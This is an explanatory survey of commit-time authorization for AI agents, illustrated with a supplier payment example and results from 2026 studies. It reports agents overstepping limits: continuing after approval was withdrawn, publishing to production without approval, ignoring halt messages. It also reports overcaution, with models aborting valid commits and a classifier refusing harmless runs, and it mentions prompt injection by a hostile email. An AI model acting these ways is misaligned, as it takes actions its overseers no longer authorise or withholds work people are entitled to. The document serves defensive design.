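A program can also check whether a record has changed without comparing its contents. Many databases can keep a version number for each record and raise it at every edit. Suppose V-17 is at version 12 at 09:50. At 10:40 the software submits the payment to the database, to be committed only if V-17 is still at version 12. The colleague's edit has raised it to 13, so the database rejects the payment. Web services offer the same protection through the If-Match header. The program sends back the version tag it last received, and the server rejects the change if the tag is out of date.

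The program that read the record has to supply the version number. Zheng and colleagues found that, under the conditions they had declared, no unsafe writes got through when the program supplied it, but 4.9 per cent of decisions led to unsafe writes when the model did. Phi-4-mini, a small model, wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7 per cent of its proposals, and 14.7 per cent of its decisions led to unsafe writes. If V-17 is at version 12 and the model writes 13, the colleague's edit raises the record to version 13, so the numbers match and the payment goes through when the edit should have stopped it.

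A version check refuses an action after any edit, even a harmless one, so needless refusals become more common as the share of harmless edits grows. In a test with sixteen programs editing records at once, they rose from 4.8 to 45.5 per cent of all attempts as that share rose from 10 to 70 per cent. When 70 per cent of edits were harmless, 33.5 per cent of attempts finished safely with a version check, compared with 77.8 per cent with a check on the action's own conditions.

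Because the version check responds to any change in the record, it also catches changes that nobody thought to list. It stopped three of the five extra hazards that the condition check had missed. It missed the other two, an exhausted quota and a new reference to a file awaiting deletion, because they were stored in other tables. It had missed the withdrawn consent in Santos-Grueiro's test in the same way.

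A version check can also detect a replacement that leaves the compared values unchanged. If the supplier withdraws INV-203 and issues a second revision for the same 4,800 euros but with a later delivery date, comparing the amounts will not reveal the change. *Global Coherence* (2026) reports a small scripted test in which a source was replaced by a new revision with an identical value. Checks on values allowed work based on the old revision to be committed in all eight cases, while two checks that reread the revision at the commit allowed it in none.

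*Authority at Commit Time* (2026) offers a compromise in which each proposal lists the records it depends on, and changes to other records don't affect it. If a listed record has changed, the software commits nothing and the agent redoes the work from current data. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar rule to reservations, which become void when a relevant version number changes. In the accounts department, redoing the work produces a new proposal, which the manager hasn't approved yet.

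The agent's behavior after a refusal depends on the notice the software returns. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different notices after 1,839 refusals, all in cases where retrying was never safe.

| What the notice contained | Models that tried again |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version had changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
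| A precondition had failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

The software would have to block these retries too. Still, the notice "the account for V-17 has changed" is evidently much more useful to an agent than "version conflict".

### Stale consent

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses the term stale consent for cases in which an approved call stays the same but commits a different effect. Dynamic references cause this in several ways, which are easy to picture in the accounts department:

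- An alias expands differently. The manager approves a message to a mailing list, and someone adds an address to the list before the agent sends it.
- A query runs again. "All undisputed invoices from V-17" meant one invoice at 09:50 and means two at 10:40.
- A default fills a gap. The call doesn't say which company account should pay, and someone changes the default account.
- A pointer moves. "The latest version of INV-203" now leads to another document.

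Other changes in the data on which the call acts can have the same result. The paper's remedy, EffectGuard, is a program that sits around the agent's tools and works with any model. It begins with a trial run, which works out the effect of a risky action without committing it. For V-17, the result might be a transfer of 4,800 euros to the account ending in 4471 and an entry marking INV-203 as settled. The person approves this resolved effect. Immediately before execution, EffectGuard works out the effect again and lets the action through only if the approved effect covers it. If E₀ is the set of changes the person approved and E₁ the set about to happen, the condition is

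E₁ ⊆ E₀

meaning that everything about to happen was in the approval. If someone leaves the mailing list, the message can still go out to the remaining members. If someone joins, it can't.

The evaluation used 1,377 valid tool calls proposed by real language models across four controlled domains and four interface designs. Interfaces that accept dynamic references created substantially more opportunities for stale consent than those that require concrete values. A company can therefore avoid part of the problem by choosing payment software that requires an account number, not just a supplier's name.

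Approving the tool, the session or the call's arguments led to unsafe, broader effects in 7.8 per cent of the proposals, or about 107 of them. Approving the exact arguments did no better than approving the tool as a whole, because the arguments hadn't changed and comparing them showed no difference.

EffectGuard committed no unsafe effects and blocked no harmless actions. Locking the approval to the original snapshot was equally safe, but it also blocked actions whose effects had not grown. Another method replaced every reference with its current value and had the person approve those values, as when the manager's form includes the account number. This worked well where it was possible, but it applied to only 49 per cent of cases and still let unsafe effects through when a pointer moved or a default filled in a missing value.

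The 7.8 per cent rate comes from controlled domains, and in a company it would depend on how often the data changes while approvals wait. EffectGuard's perfect score also holds only if the trial run predicts the real effect and nothing changes between the last comparison and the commit.

The containment rule also has a weakness, at least if software applies it literally. A payment that sends the 4,800 euros but no longer marks INV-203 as settled would pass, because it makes fewer changes than the manager approved. The invoice would then stay open, and someone might pay it again. Requiring the two sets to be equal would stop that payment, but it would also hold back the message whenever someone left the mailing list.

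### Trial runs inside a database

EffectMatch, the software in *Beyond Approved Actions*, requires the actual changes to match the approved changes exactly. When an action changes a database, EffectMatch runs the command inside a transaction and keeps the transaction open to inspect every change before any becomes permanent. Suppose the approved command marks an invoice as paid, and a trigger (a rule that makes the database react to a change) also inserts a notification. The command reports success, but EffectMatch finds two changes where the approval allows one, and reverses both.

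In a test on three public database tasks, triggers added a write, dropped a row or altered a value while the commands stayed the same. A rule that checked only the commands let all 27 faulty runs commit. EffectMatch rejected all 27 and committed the nine correct runs. On twelve tasks from shopping, customer support and travel, it rejected all 117 incorrect results and kept all 36 correct ones.

The agent must have no part in defining the approved result, since a misled agent would simply describe the wrong payment correctly.

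EffectMatch locks the tables it watches until the transaction ends, so holding a trial open while the manager decides would be impractical. The software therefore has to save the approved result and run the command again at execution.

### Actions that cannot be tried first

A company can try out a payment in its own database and undo it, but it can't do that with real money sent to a bank. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts a change as reversible only if the software can restore the earlier state from a recent snapshot without anyone else's help, which rules out emails and public posts. *CoAgent* (2026), which coordinates several agents working on the same systems, lists payments among the operations that can't be reversed. It marks the tools for such operations in advance and holds each call to them until every agent ahead of the one making the call has committed, so that a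 later conflict can't require undoing the call.

The accounts department can do something similar by splitting the payment into steps. The software can look up the account, calculate the amount and prepare the ledger entry on a trial basis, compare all of this with the approval, and contact the bank last. This tests everything except the bank's behaviour.

How EffectMatch handles outside services depends on how much of the connection it controls. If every request has to pass through it and the service recognises repeated requests, EffectMatch builds the request from the approved result rather than the agent's wording. If it has less control, it restricts the request as far as it can. In both cases, it examines the evidence afterwards and stops dependent steps if the result is wrong or unknown. For V-17, it would leave INV-203 open and hold any later step that relies on its settlement until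 the bank confirms the transfer. This would not recover money already sent to the wrong account.

Another option is to rehearse the action on a copy. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security system that tries each countermeasure on a replica of the company's network, partly to avoid cutting off a server that everything else depends on. When it acts on its own, it may take only reversible measures and must prepare a script to undo each one. A replica is useful only as far as it matches the original. A bank's test system could show that a payment request is correctly formatted, but not that 4477 belongs to V-17.

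An undo command doesn't guarantee recovery either. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a sound claim that software can restore something requires the relevant earlier state, the authority to restore it, a verified recovery path, protection for work done since, and no irreversible effects outside the system. After a misdirected payment, the company knows the earlier state but has no authority to take 4,800 euros out of a stranger's account, so the comparison before the transfer has to catch the mistake.

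### Where each value came from

Some values have no authoritative record to fetch them from. The amount on INV-204 may exist only in a document the supplier wrote, and an outsider who can send invoices can write anything in one. The software then needs a rule for which fields it may fill from such a document.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, proposes one. Let W be text that an outsider could have written or influenced, and X a protected field, meaning one that selects, authorises or shapes the action. The rule is

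W ↛ X unless W → D → X

where the arrows show influence and D is a typed release, a value that trusted code has checked and released for one particular field. In his example, a coding agent reads an error log. The log may supply the path of the file that failed, once trusted code has checked that path. It may not choose the tool, mark a change as approved or trigger another attempt.

For INV-204, a typed release could copy the amount from the invoice into the amount field after checking that it is a sum in euros and matches the purchase order. The account field would accept a value only from the supplier record, so the invoice could not fill it. The payment reference could contain the supplier's own wording, as long as no later program treated it as an instruction.

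The rule covers influence as well as copying. If a hostile email persuades the model to pay V-31 instead of V-17, the software has to treat the field as influenced by an outsider, because the email caused the choice even though the text "V-31" comes from the company's own list.

Tracing that influence through a model is difficult, and the system mostly avoids having to do it. If a company runs the model itself, the software can have the model write each protected field from a separate prompt that leaves out untrusted text. If a provider hosts the model, one step reads the untrusted text and passes on checked facts, and another step, which never sees that text, fills the protected fields. In that case, the company has to trust the provider's internal workings.

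Before execution, a final check links the action, the evidence for each field, the identity under which the agent acts, and the snapshot used for the checks. If any of these changes afterwards, the software refuses the action. Including the identity also prevents the agent from using the wrong bank key, if each key belongs to a separate identity.

Santos-Grueiro tested the system on 400 coding episodes and observed no unauthorised actions being executed. The agents completed 231 of the tasks safely. Another 73 episodes failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because the model produced an action that the system didn't authorise, and 35 because an authorised action didn't solve the task. In a separate set of 300 adversarial cases, models proposed unauthorised values in 196, so the final check was needed. In another test, checking only a call's format let an unauthorised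 action through in all 192 cases.

The rules take work to write. The policies in the study covered 24 tools with 149 fields, and an initial audit found 18 problems, including an approval field that accepted ordinary language. A value can also come from the right source and still be wrong. The account ending in 4477 comes from the supplier record, as it should, so this check would accept it. Only comparing it with the approved number would reveal the colleague's edit.

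### A list of preconditions

UT Austin's slides combine these methods by storing a list of preconditions in the action that the person approves. Before it acts, the program in the slides has to confirm that:

- the file has the same digest
- the code is still at the same revision
- no student has attempted the quiz
- the list of recipients still leads to the same student
- nobody has published the quiz

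Checking the revision is a version check, and checking the recipients guards against a changed alias. Because the preconditions are part of the approved action, the person can see what the software will check and object if something is missing. A list for the V-17 payment might require that the account number is the approved one, that INV-203 is unpaid, undisputed and still for 4,800 euros, that the company hasn't blocked the supplier, and that the money comes from the euro account, so a change to the supplier's telephone number wouldn't stop the payment.

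Conditions are easy to leave off such a list. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of omissions by removing one condition at a time. Removing the permission condition let through every unsafe change in permission, but removing the data integrity condition let through no unsafe changes, because another condition happened to cover the same cases. A company could test its own list the same way before relying on it.

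Conditions that involve several records need more care. In another of their tests, an agent was to delete a file only if no other record referred to it. Adding that condition to the delete command worked when the reference already existed. But in all 100 trials in which another program was still adding a reference, the command didn't detect it and deleted the file. Requiring both programs to lock the file's record before doing anything else fixed the problem and added about 0.2 milliseconds. The accounts department could protect a shared budget this way, as long as every program that spends from it takes the same lock.

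## Checking authority again when the action takes effect

The preconditions listed for the V-17 payment cover the bank account, the invoice and the supplier, but not the manager's approval. If the manager withdraws approval at 10:20, the preconditions all still hold at 10:40 and the payment goes out. Adding "the approval is still in force" to the list helps, but a program that checks each item separately can find them all true and still release an action that nobody currently approves.

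### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro proposes a stricter rule, commit-time authorization. An action may take effect only if at least one justification is complete and current at the commit. If C is the set of justifications on offer and x the configuration at the commit, the rule is

some J in C has Valid(x, J)

His definition of a change after approval compared a justification at two moments. This rule looks only at the later one, and it spells out what "valid" requires:

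| Part | What must hold at the commit | V-17 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval names the exact effect | The manager approved 4,800 euros to V-17 for INV-203 and hasn't withdrawn |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | Record V-17 still shows the account ending in 4471 |
| Dependencies | Every step that had to come first has finished | The bank has the second confirmation it requires above 3,000 euros |
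| Binding | The request is the one the approval covers | Payer, supplier, amount and reference all match |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled the path by which the request arrived | The run that submits the payment is still active |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding, but it can leave out the other parts for actions that don't need them. Facts stated in the request belong to the binding, and facts outside the request are premises. The account number is therefore part of the binding if the request contains it, and a premise if the payment software looks it up in V-17.

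The facts that determine whether an approval still holds are usually kept in different systems. The approval service records whether the manager has withdrawn it, the supplier database holds the account number, and the workflow software tracks cancelled runs. A working password or access key doesn't establish any of these facts. As *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out, another agent may already have spent the authorised amount, or an earlier attempt at the same action may have succeeded. *Beyond Approved Actions* says an approval should also become void if the agent's plan or the policy in force changes.

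### Two approvals that combine into a third

In Santos-Grueiro's own example of pooling, the mixing of two approvals described earlier, an agent tries to change the status of support ticket 42.

1. The approver gives approval 3 for the change while the ticket is at version 7.
2. Someone edits the ticket, which moves to version 8.
3. The approver gives approval 4 for the same change at version 8.
4. The approver withdraws approval 4. Nobody has withdrawn approval 3.

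| Evidence | Is the approval live? | Does it name the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it names version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes, it names version 8 |
| Parts of both | Yes, from approval 3 | Yes, from approval 4 |

Both parts in the last row are genuine and up to date, but the approver has withdrawn the only approval for the ticket as it now stands.

The faulty program checks only that each part comes from some justification, so it accepts parts taken from different ones. Commit-time authorization requires a single justification to supply every part. To enforce this, each system signs its statement together with its justification's identifier, and the checking program rejects any set in which the identifiers differ. If approval 4 were still live, the program would reject the mixed set and then accept approval 4's own complete set, so the stricter rule doesn't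 block an action that somebody still approves.

Santos-Grueiro tested this with LangChain's approval step, using a case he built himself. The program performed the write on the mixed approval when the comparison of identifiers was switched off, and refused when it was on. The danger is easiest to imagine in a company where one team writes the check on approvals and another writes the check on records.

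### Why a matching version is not consent

A version check misses a withdrawn approval because the approval and the record have different owners, and a withdrawal leaves the record's version unchanged. Santos-Grueiro showed this in a test of five designs, with separate services for approvals and tickets. The ticket stayed at version 7 while only the approvals changed. Two of the designs reread both services before writing and gave the same results, so they share a column here. Each combination ran fifteen times, three times with each of five models, and gave the same outcome every time.

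| What happened to the approval | No check | Version check | Reread both services, then write | CommitGate with a reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Authorised write | Authorised write | Authorised write | Authorised write |
| It lapsed before the check | Unauthorised write | Unauthorised write | Refused | Refused |
| It lapsed after the check | Unauthorised write | Unauthorised write | Unauthorised write | Refused |
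| It lapsed, but a second approval covered the write | Authorised write | Authorised write | Authorised write | Authorised write |

Even after the approval is reread, a withdrawal can go unnoticed if it arrives between the reread and the write. The reservation described earlier prevents this here, because the approval service won't issue a reservation after the approval has lapsed.

### CommitGate

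CommitGate is the program Santos-Grueiro wrote to apply the rule. For the V-17 payment it would work like this:

1. The agent submits the call, with identifiers for the approvals that might cover it. It can't write or alter the evidence.
2. Trusted code collects signed statements from the approval service, the supplier database and the workflow software.
3. CommitGate takes the justifications one at a time. It checks that no part is missing, that the signatures are genuine, that the statements belong together, that the facts are current and that the request matches.
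4. It sends the payment on with the first justification that passes. If none does, it refuses and reports whether evidence was missing or had failed a check.
5. The payment service checks again, in the same atomic operation as the payment.

A yes at the third step is provisional because the manager may withdraw approval a moment later, so the fifth step provides the protection. There, the payment service reconsiders all the justifications, not just the one CommitGate picked, because the finance director's approval may still cover the payment after the manager's has lapsed.

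In a test on three small services, four setups each faced twelve authorised and twelve unauthorised writes, and all four let the authorised writes through. With no check, all twelve unauthorised writes also went through, and with a reread of the record beforehand, nine did. A service that made the full check itself, atomically, let none through, and adding CommitGate in front of it gave the same result. CommitGate is therefore unnecessary for safety where the payment service can make that check itself. It is still useful for explaining refusals and for letting several services share one checking program, which ran unchanged on systems with quite different policies. Santos-Grueiro scripted the cases and fixed the expected outcomes beforehand, so the test confirms that the software follows its rule but doesn't estimate how often a real company would have a problem.

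Engineers who build long-running workflows give similar advice. In *Dealing with Authorization/Execution Drift (TOCTOU) in long-running workflows*, a discussion on the forum of the workflow software Temporal, one participant warns that a separate recheck step only moves the gap between check and action, and recommends putting the check inside the step that acts. The same participant warns that one of Temporal's functions stores a result in the workflow's history and replays it later, so an "authorised" result from before a long wait can be mistaken for a new one. The engineer who started the thread adds that stopping the workflow at this check does not undo what earlier steps have done.

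The check takes little time. On average, CommitGate's decision took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler program applying the same policy, on a path that took about 47 to 57 milliseconds in all. Because the simpler program also checked authority, the difference is the time added by CommitGate's signed evidence, not the full time spent checking.

### Approval as a change of state

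Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, gives the person's answer a different role. Faramesh is software that stands between agents and their tools. It converts each proposed action to a standard form A and computes

Eval(A, P, S) ∈ {permit, defer, deny}

where P is the company's policy and S the current state, including budgets, limits and approvals. "Defer" makes the action wait, for example for a person. When the person approves, the action still doesn't run. The approval becomes part of S, and the software evaluates the action again.

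Suppose the policy requires a manager's approval for payments above 1,000 euros and forbids payments to blocked suppliers. At 09:50 the first evaluation of the V-17 payment returns "defer". At 09:58 a colleague blocks the supplier, and at 10:00 the manager, who doesn't know about the block, approves the payment. The second evaluation returns "deny". Without it, the system would have made the payment as soon as the manager approved.

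Evaluating the policy again at execution has the advantage that one rule decides every case, and a policy that becomes stricter during the wait applies to actions already in the queue. But the second evaluation checks whether the policy permits the payment now. It doesn't by itself compare the current facts with those the manager saw. If a colleague edits the bank account at 09:55 and the policy has no rule about edited accounts, the evaluation still returns "permit". Commit-time authorization ties the approval to a specific version of the record, so the approval fails if there is a later version.

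Faramesh evaluates the payment again when the manager answers at 10:00, but the payment doesn't commit until 10:40. The permit can have an expiry time, after which the software must evaluate the payment again, and an operator can revoke the permit. In Fatmi's tests, permits also contained the policy version and a digest of the state, and none of 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy succeeded. The specification is less consistent about whether the permit must be checked when the action is carried out. One passage requires the software that carries out the action to make this check, but the implementation notes describe it as an optional extra layer. A company that left out the check could pay at 10:40 based on an evaluation made at 10:00.

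### What agent frameworks recheck

Common frameworks do much less. LangChain's approval step matches each answer to a waiting call by its position in the list. The toolkit of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, runs every waiting action once a person confirms. Santos-Grueiro found that neither rereads the approval or any outside fact when the tool runs. The audit of runtimes found that OpenAI's toolkit checks the call's parameters. Claude Code's documentation describes a second check of where a file path leads when the program opens the file. These last two checks each cover one part of a justification on one kind of tool.

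In one test, five models edited tickets through LangChain, and the owner was meant to change a relevant fact after the model had requested a write. The change took place in 23 of 25 runs, and LangChain carried out all 28 pending writes, although none was still authorised. The models had no turn between the change and the write, so a more careful model would have done no better. In matching runs with CommitGate's check added, the software refused all 28 writes. After a refusal, the four models that ran on outside servers always read the ticket again before doing anything else. In those 20 runs, they then made 19 authorised writes and no unauthorised ones.

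*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap in Agno, using simulated bank transfers. In one set of runs, the person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve, and Agno made the transfer anyway, in all four runs with each of three models. In another set, the person sent a message withdrawing approval for one transfer and approving another. Agno executed the old transfer before the model had processed the message, again in all four runs with each model. If the manager types "don't pay V-17 after all" into the chat at 10:20, the message has no effect until something changes the stored approval.

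An action can go ahead even after a person refuses it. Deng and colleagues replayed 59 comparable public workflows for n8n, a tool that links services together, and four carried out the action after the person chose "Reject". One of them took its rejection branch but wrote "Approved" in the status field. Checking that an approval is in force when the action takes effect would stop all four. This check would not fix the opposite fault, which they found in CrewAI. After a pause in workflows with parallel or branching steps, the software recorded the person's approval but did not run the action in 336 of 672 runs.

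### Whether agents notice by themselves

An agent might simply stop if it saw that the manager had withdrawn approval. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks on local services, instructing each model to make a change only while the approval, and the conditions under which it was given, still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed another relevant fact. The agent received no signal in one version, a factual notice with the result of its preparation step in another, and a tool for checking the current status in a third. The table shows in how many runs, out of 36 unless stated, the agent completed the task with an unauthorised change. None of these runs had a final check.

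| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

The "no signal" figures make the models look worse than they should, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no way to discover the change, so finishing the task was bound to count as unauthorised. The other 14 runs are more informative because the agent could have discovered the change with its ordinary reading tools. GPT-5.6 Sol still completed 8 of them without authority, and Sonnet 5.5 completed 9. The models often didn't check again after reading that an action was approved.

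The notice worked very well for the three stronger models, and chance differences between runs don't fully explain the result. Among pairs of runs that were identical until the change, unauthorised completions fell from 17 to 0 out of 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 29 to 0 out of 34 for Sonnet 5.5. Qwen, a much smaller model, often sent the write together with the preparation request, before a notice could arrive. This accounts for 12 of its 15 failures in the notice runs.

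The status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol asked for the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet 5.5 in 12, Gemma in 6 and Qwen in none. A company can't assume that its agent will check on the manager's approval just because it has a way to do so.

The comparison between Fable 5 and other models is weak because Anthropic's service refused 107 of Fable 5's 288 runs in this study, under a cybersecurity rule that also catches harmless work. It refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the remaining runs aren't a fair sample. Fable 5 made 18, 0 and 17 unauthorised completions when counted over all 36 planned runs in each column, including refusals, and the pattern is the same.

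Older models were less likely to obey even a direct order to stop. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, had agents inspect a server and, partway through, sent them a message to halt. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 runs. They never mentioned the message when it came at the end of a tool's output, and when it came in the conversation they acknowledged it every time but carried on. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 per cent of runs. Software that ended the agent's loop when it detected the message stopped all 120 runs across six models. The newer models did act on Santos-Grueiro's notices, which also arrived in tool output, but his instructions had stated the rule in advance, and Munirathinam's task may have seemed too harmless to abandon.

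A model that stops readily may also stop too often, which in the accounts department would leave many suppliers unpaid. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, models saw a record marked valid or invalid and had to commit or abort. Qwen committed 207 of 215 invalid records. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only 4, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones, explaining that it wanted to check again, which the test didn't allow. Sonnet 5.5 committed no invalid records, but only 22 of the 54 valid ones.

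Notices that approval has been withdrawn are still worth sending, because they let the agent avoid attempts that would be refused and look for another way to do the job. They can't replace the final check, since the manager may withdraw approval after the agent last checks for notices.

### Code published after a withdrawal

Santos-Grueiro also tested agents on a longer task in OpenHands. Each had to fix an old bug in Requests, a widely used Python library, then run the tests, record the change and publish it. A separate service held one approval for publishing to production, the live version, and another for staging, a trial version. In some runs, the owner withdrew the production approval after the agent had read it.

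GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 made twelve such runs between them in which the service checked only that the code repository was consistent. All twelve published to production without approval. When the service checked for approval at publication, none of twelve runs did. In twelve more runs, nobody had withdrawn approval, and all published normally. Santos-Grueiro expected the first two results, because whether the service blocks an unapproved publication depends on whether it checks for approval.

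The models were free to choose what to do after the refusal. In eleven of the twelve protected runs, they published to staging, which the release instructions named as the fallback and which had its own approval. In the twelfth, the agent stopped. None of the agents had asked about the status before the first attempt. Every version these models published passed its tests, including the twelve published without approval, so nothing in the code would have alerted anyone. Qwen and Gemma mostly failed to finish the work even when nothing changed, so their runs provide little evidence about withdrawals.

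The usual measures of agent performance miss this too. Santos-Grueiro added an approval that the owner could withdraw to three tasks from τ-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark. When he withdrew it just before the first database change, four of the five models still made the change in all three of their runs. The official scorer gave each of these runs full credit because it compares only the final database with the expected one. With the approval check in place, the same runs scored zero because the change never happened, so a company that chose its software by this score would choose the version without the check.

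### Conditions for the check to work

A final check protects only the actions that pass through it. If the accounts agent can also log in to the bank's website, it can still make a payment there that the software has refused. Zheng and Yang (2026), who describe a related design in *CONTINUITY*, point out that email, a browser and a command line can all send the same data to an outsider, so the check has to cover the kind of effect, not one tool's name. Even in a laboratory, it is hard to confirm that every action passes through the check. Fatmi reports that no deliberate attempt to bypass Faramesh succeeded, yet a separate measure implies that about seven in 10,000 attempts in normal operation ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes these to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced.

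The policy also has to name every fact that matters. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* reports that, in its own tests, a check covering only the action let through 60.5 per cent of invalid commits, one covering only state and authority let through 39.0 per cent, and one covering both let through none. On a set of 2,560 attacks that Zheng and Yang had written for their own system, the check covering both let through 25 per cent, because the attacks also broke conditions that the check's policy didn't include, such as rules about where a value came from. Zheng and Yang's system let none through, as expected on its own test set.

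When Santos-Grueiro ran that system's unmodified code, it refused a permit as soon as someone had withdrawn the approval behind it, whereas his own reservations stay valid after a withdrawal until they expire. But the system accepted a permit given for version 7 of a ticket after the ticket had moved to version 8, which CommitGate refuses.

The systems that supply the evidence must report it accurately, because a signature shows which system made a statement, not whether the statement is true. Zheng and Yang note that an attacker who controls the service that issues the original approvals defeats every later check that relies on it, while one who controls a later component must still get past the others. When Santos-Grueiro fed CommitGate false reports that withdrawn evidence was current, its initial check passed on all three of his services. Ordinary mistakes have similar results. When approvals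 carried only a sequence number and not the action they covered, even the protected services accepted an approval for a different action. Including the whole action in the signed approval, a change of about thirty lines, prevented this.

He also proved the rule's main properties with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proofs show that if every write goes through the atomic check, each write has a complete justification under the policy. The proof that no mixture of two approvals gets through also assumes honest issuers, identifiers that never repeat and a policy that requires a premise. All of the proofs are about a mathematical model and don't establish that the services he built match it.

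A record can be wrong even if it hasn't changed since approval. Suppose a fraudster had persuaded a colleague to change the account in V-17 at 09:30, twenty minutes before the agent read it. The manager would have approved the fraudster's account at 10:00, the record would be unchanged at 10:40, and every part of the justification would still hold.
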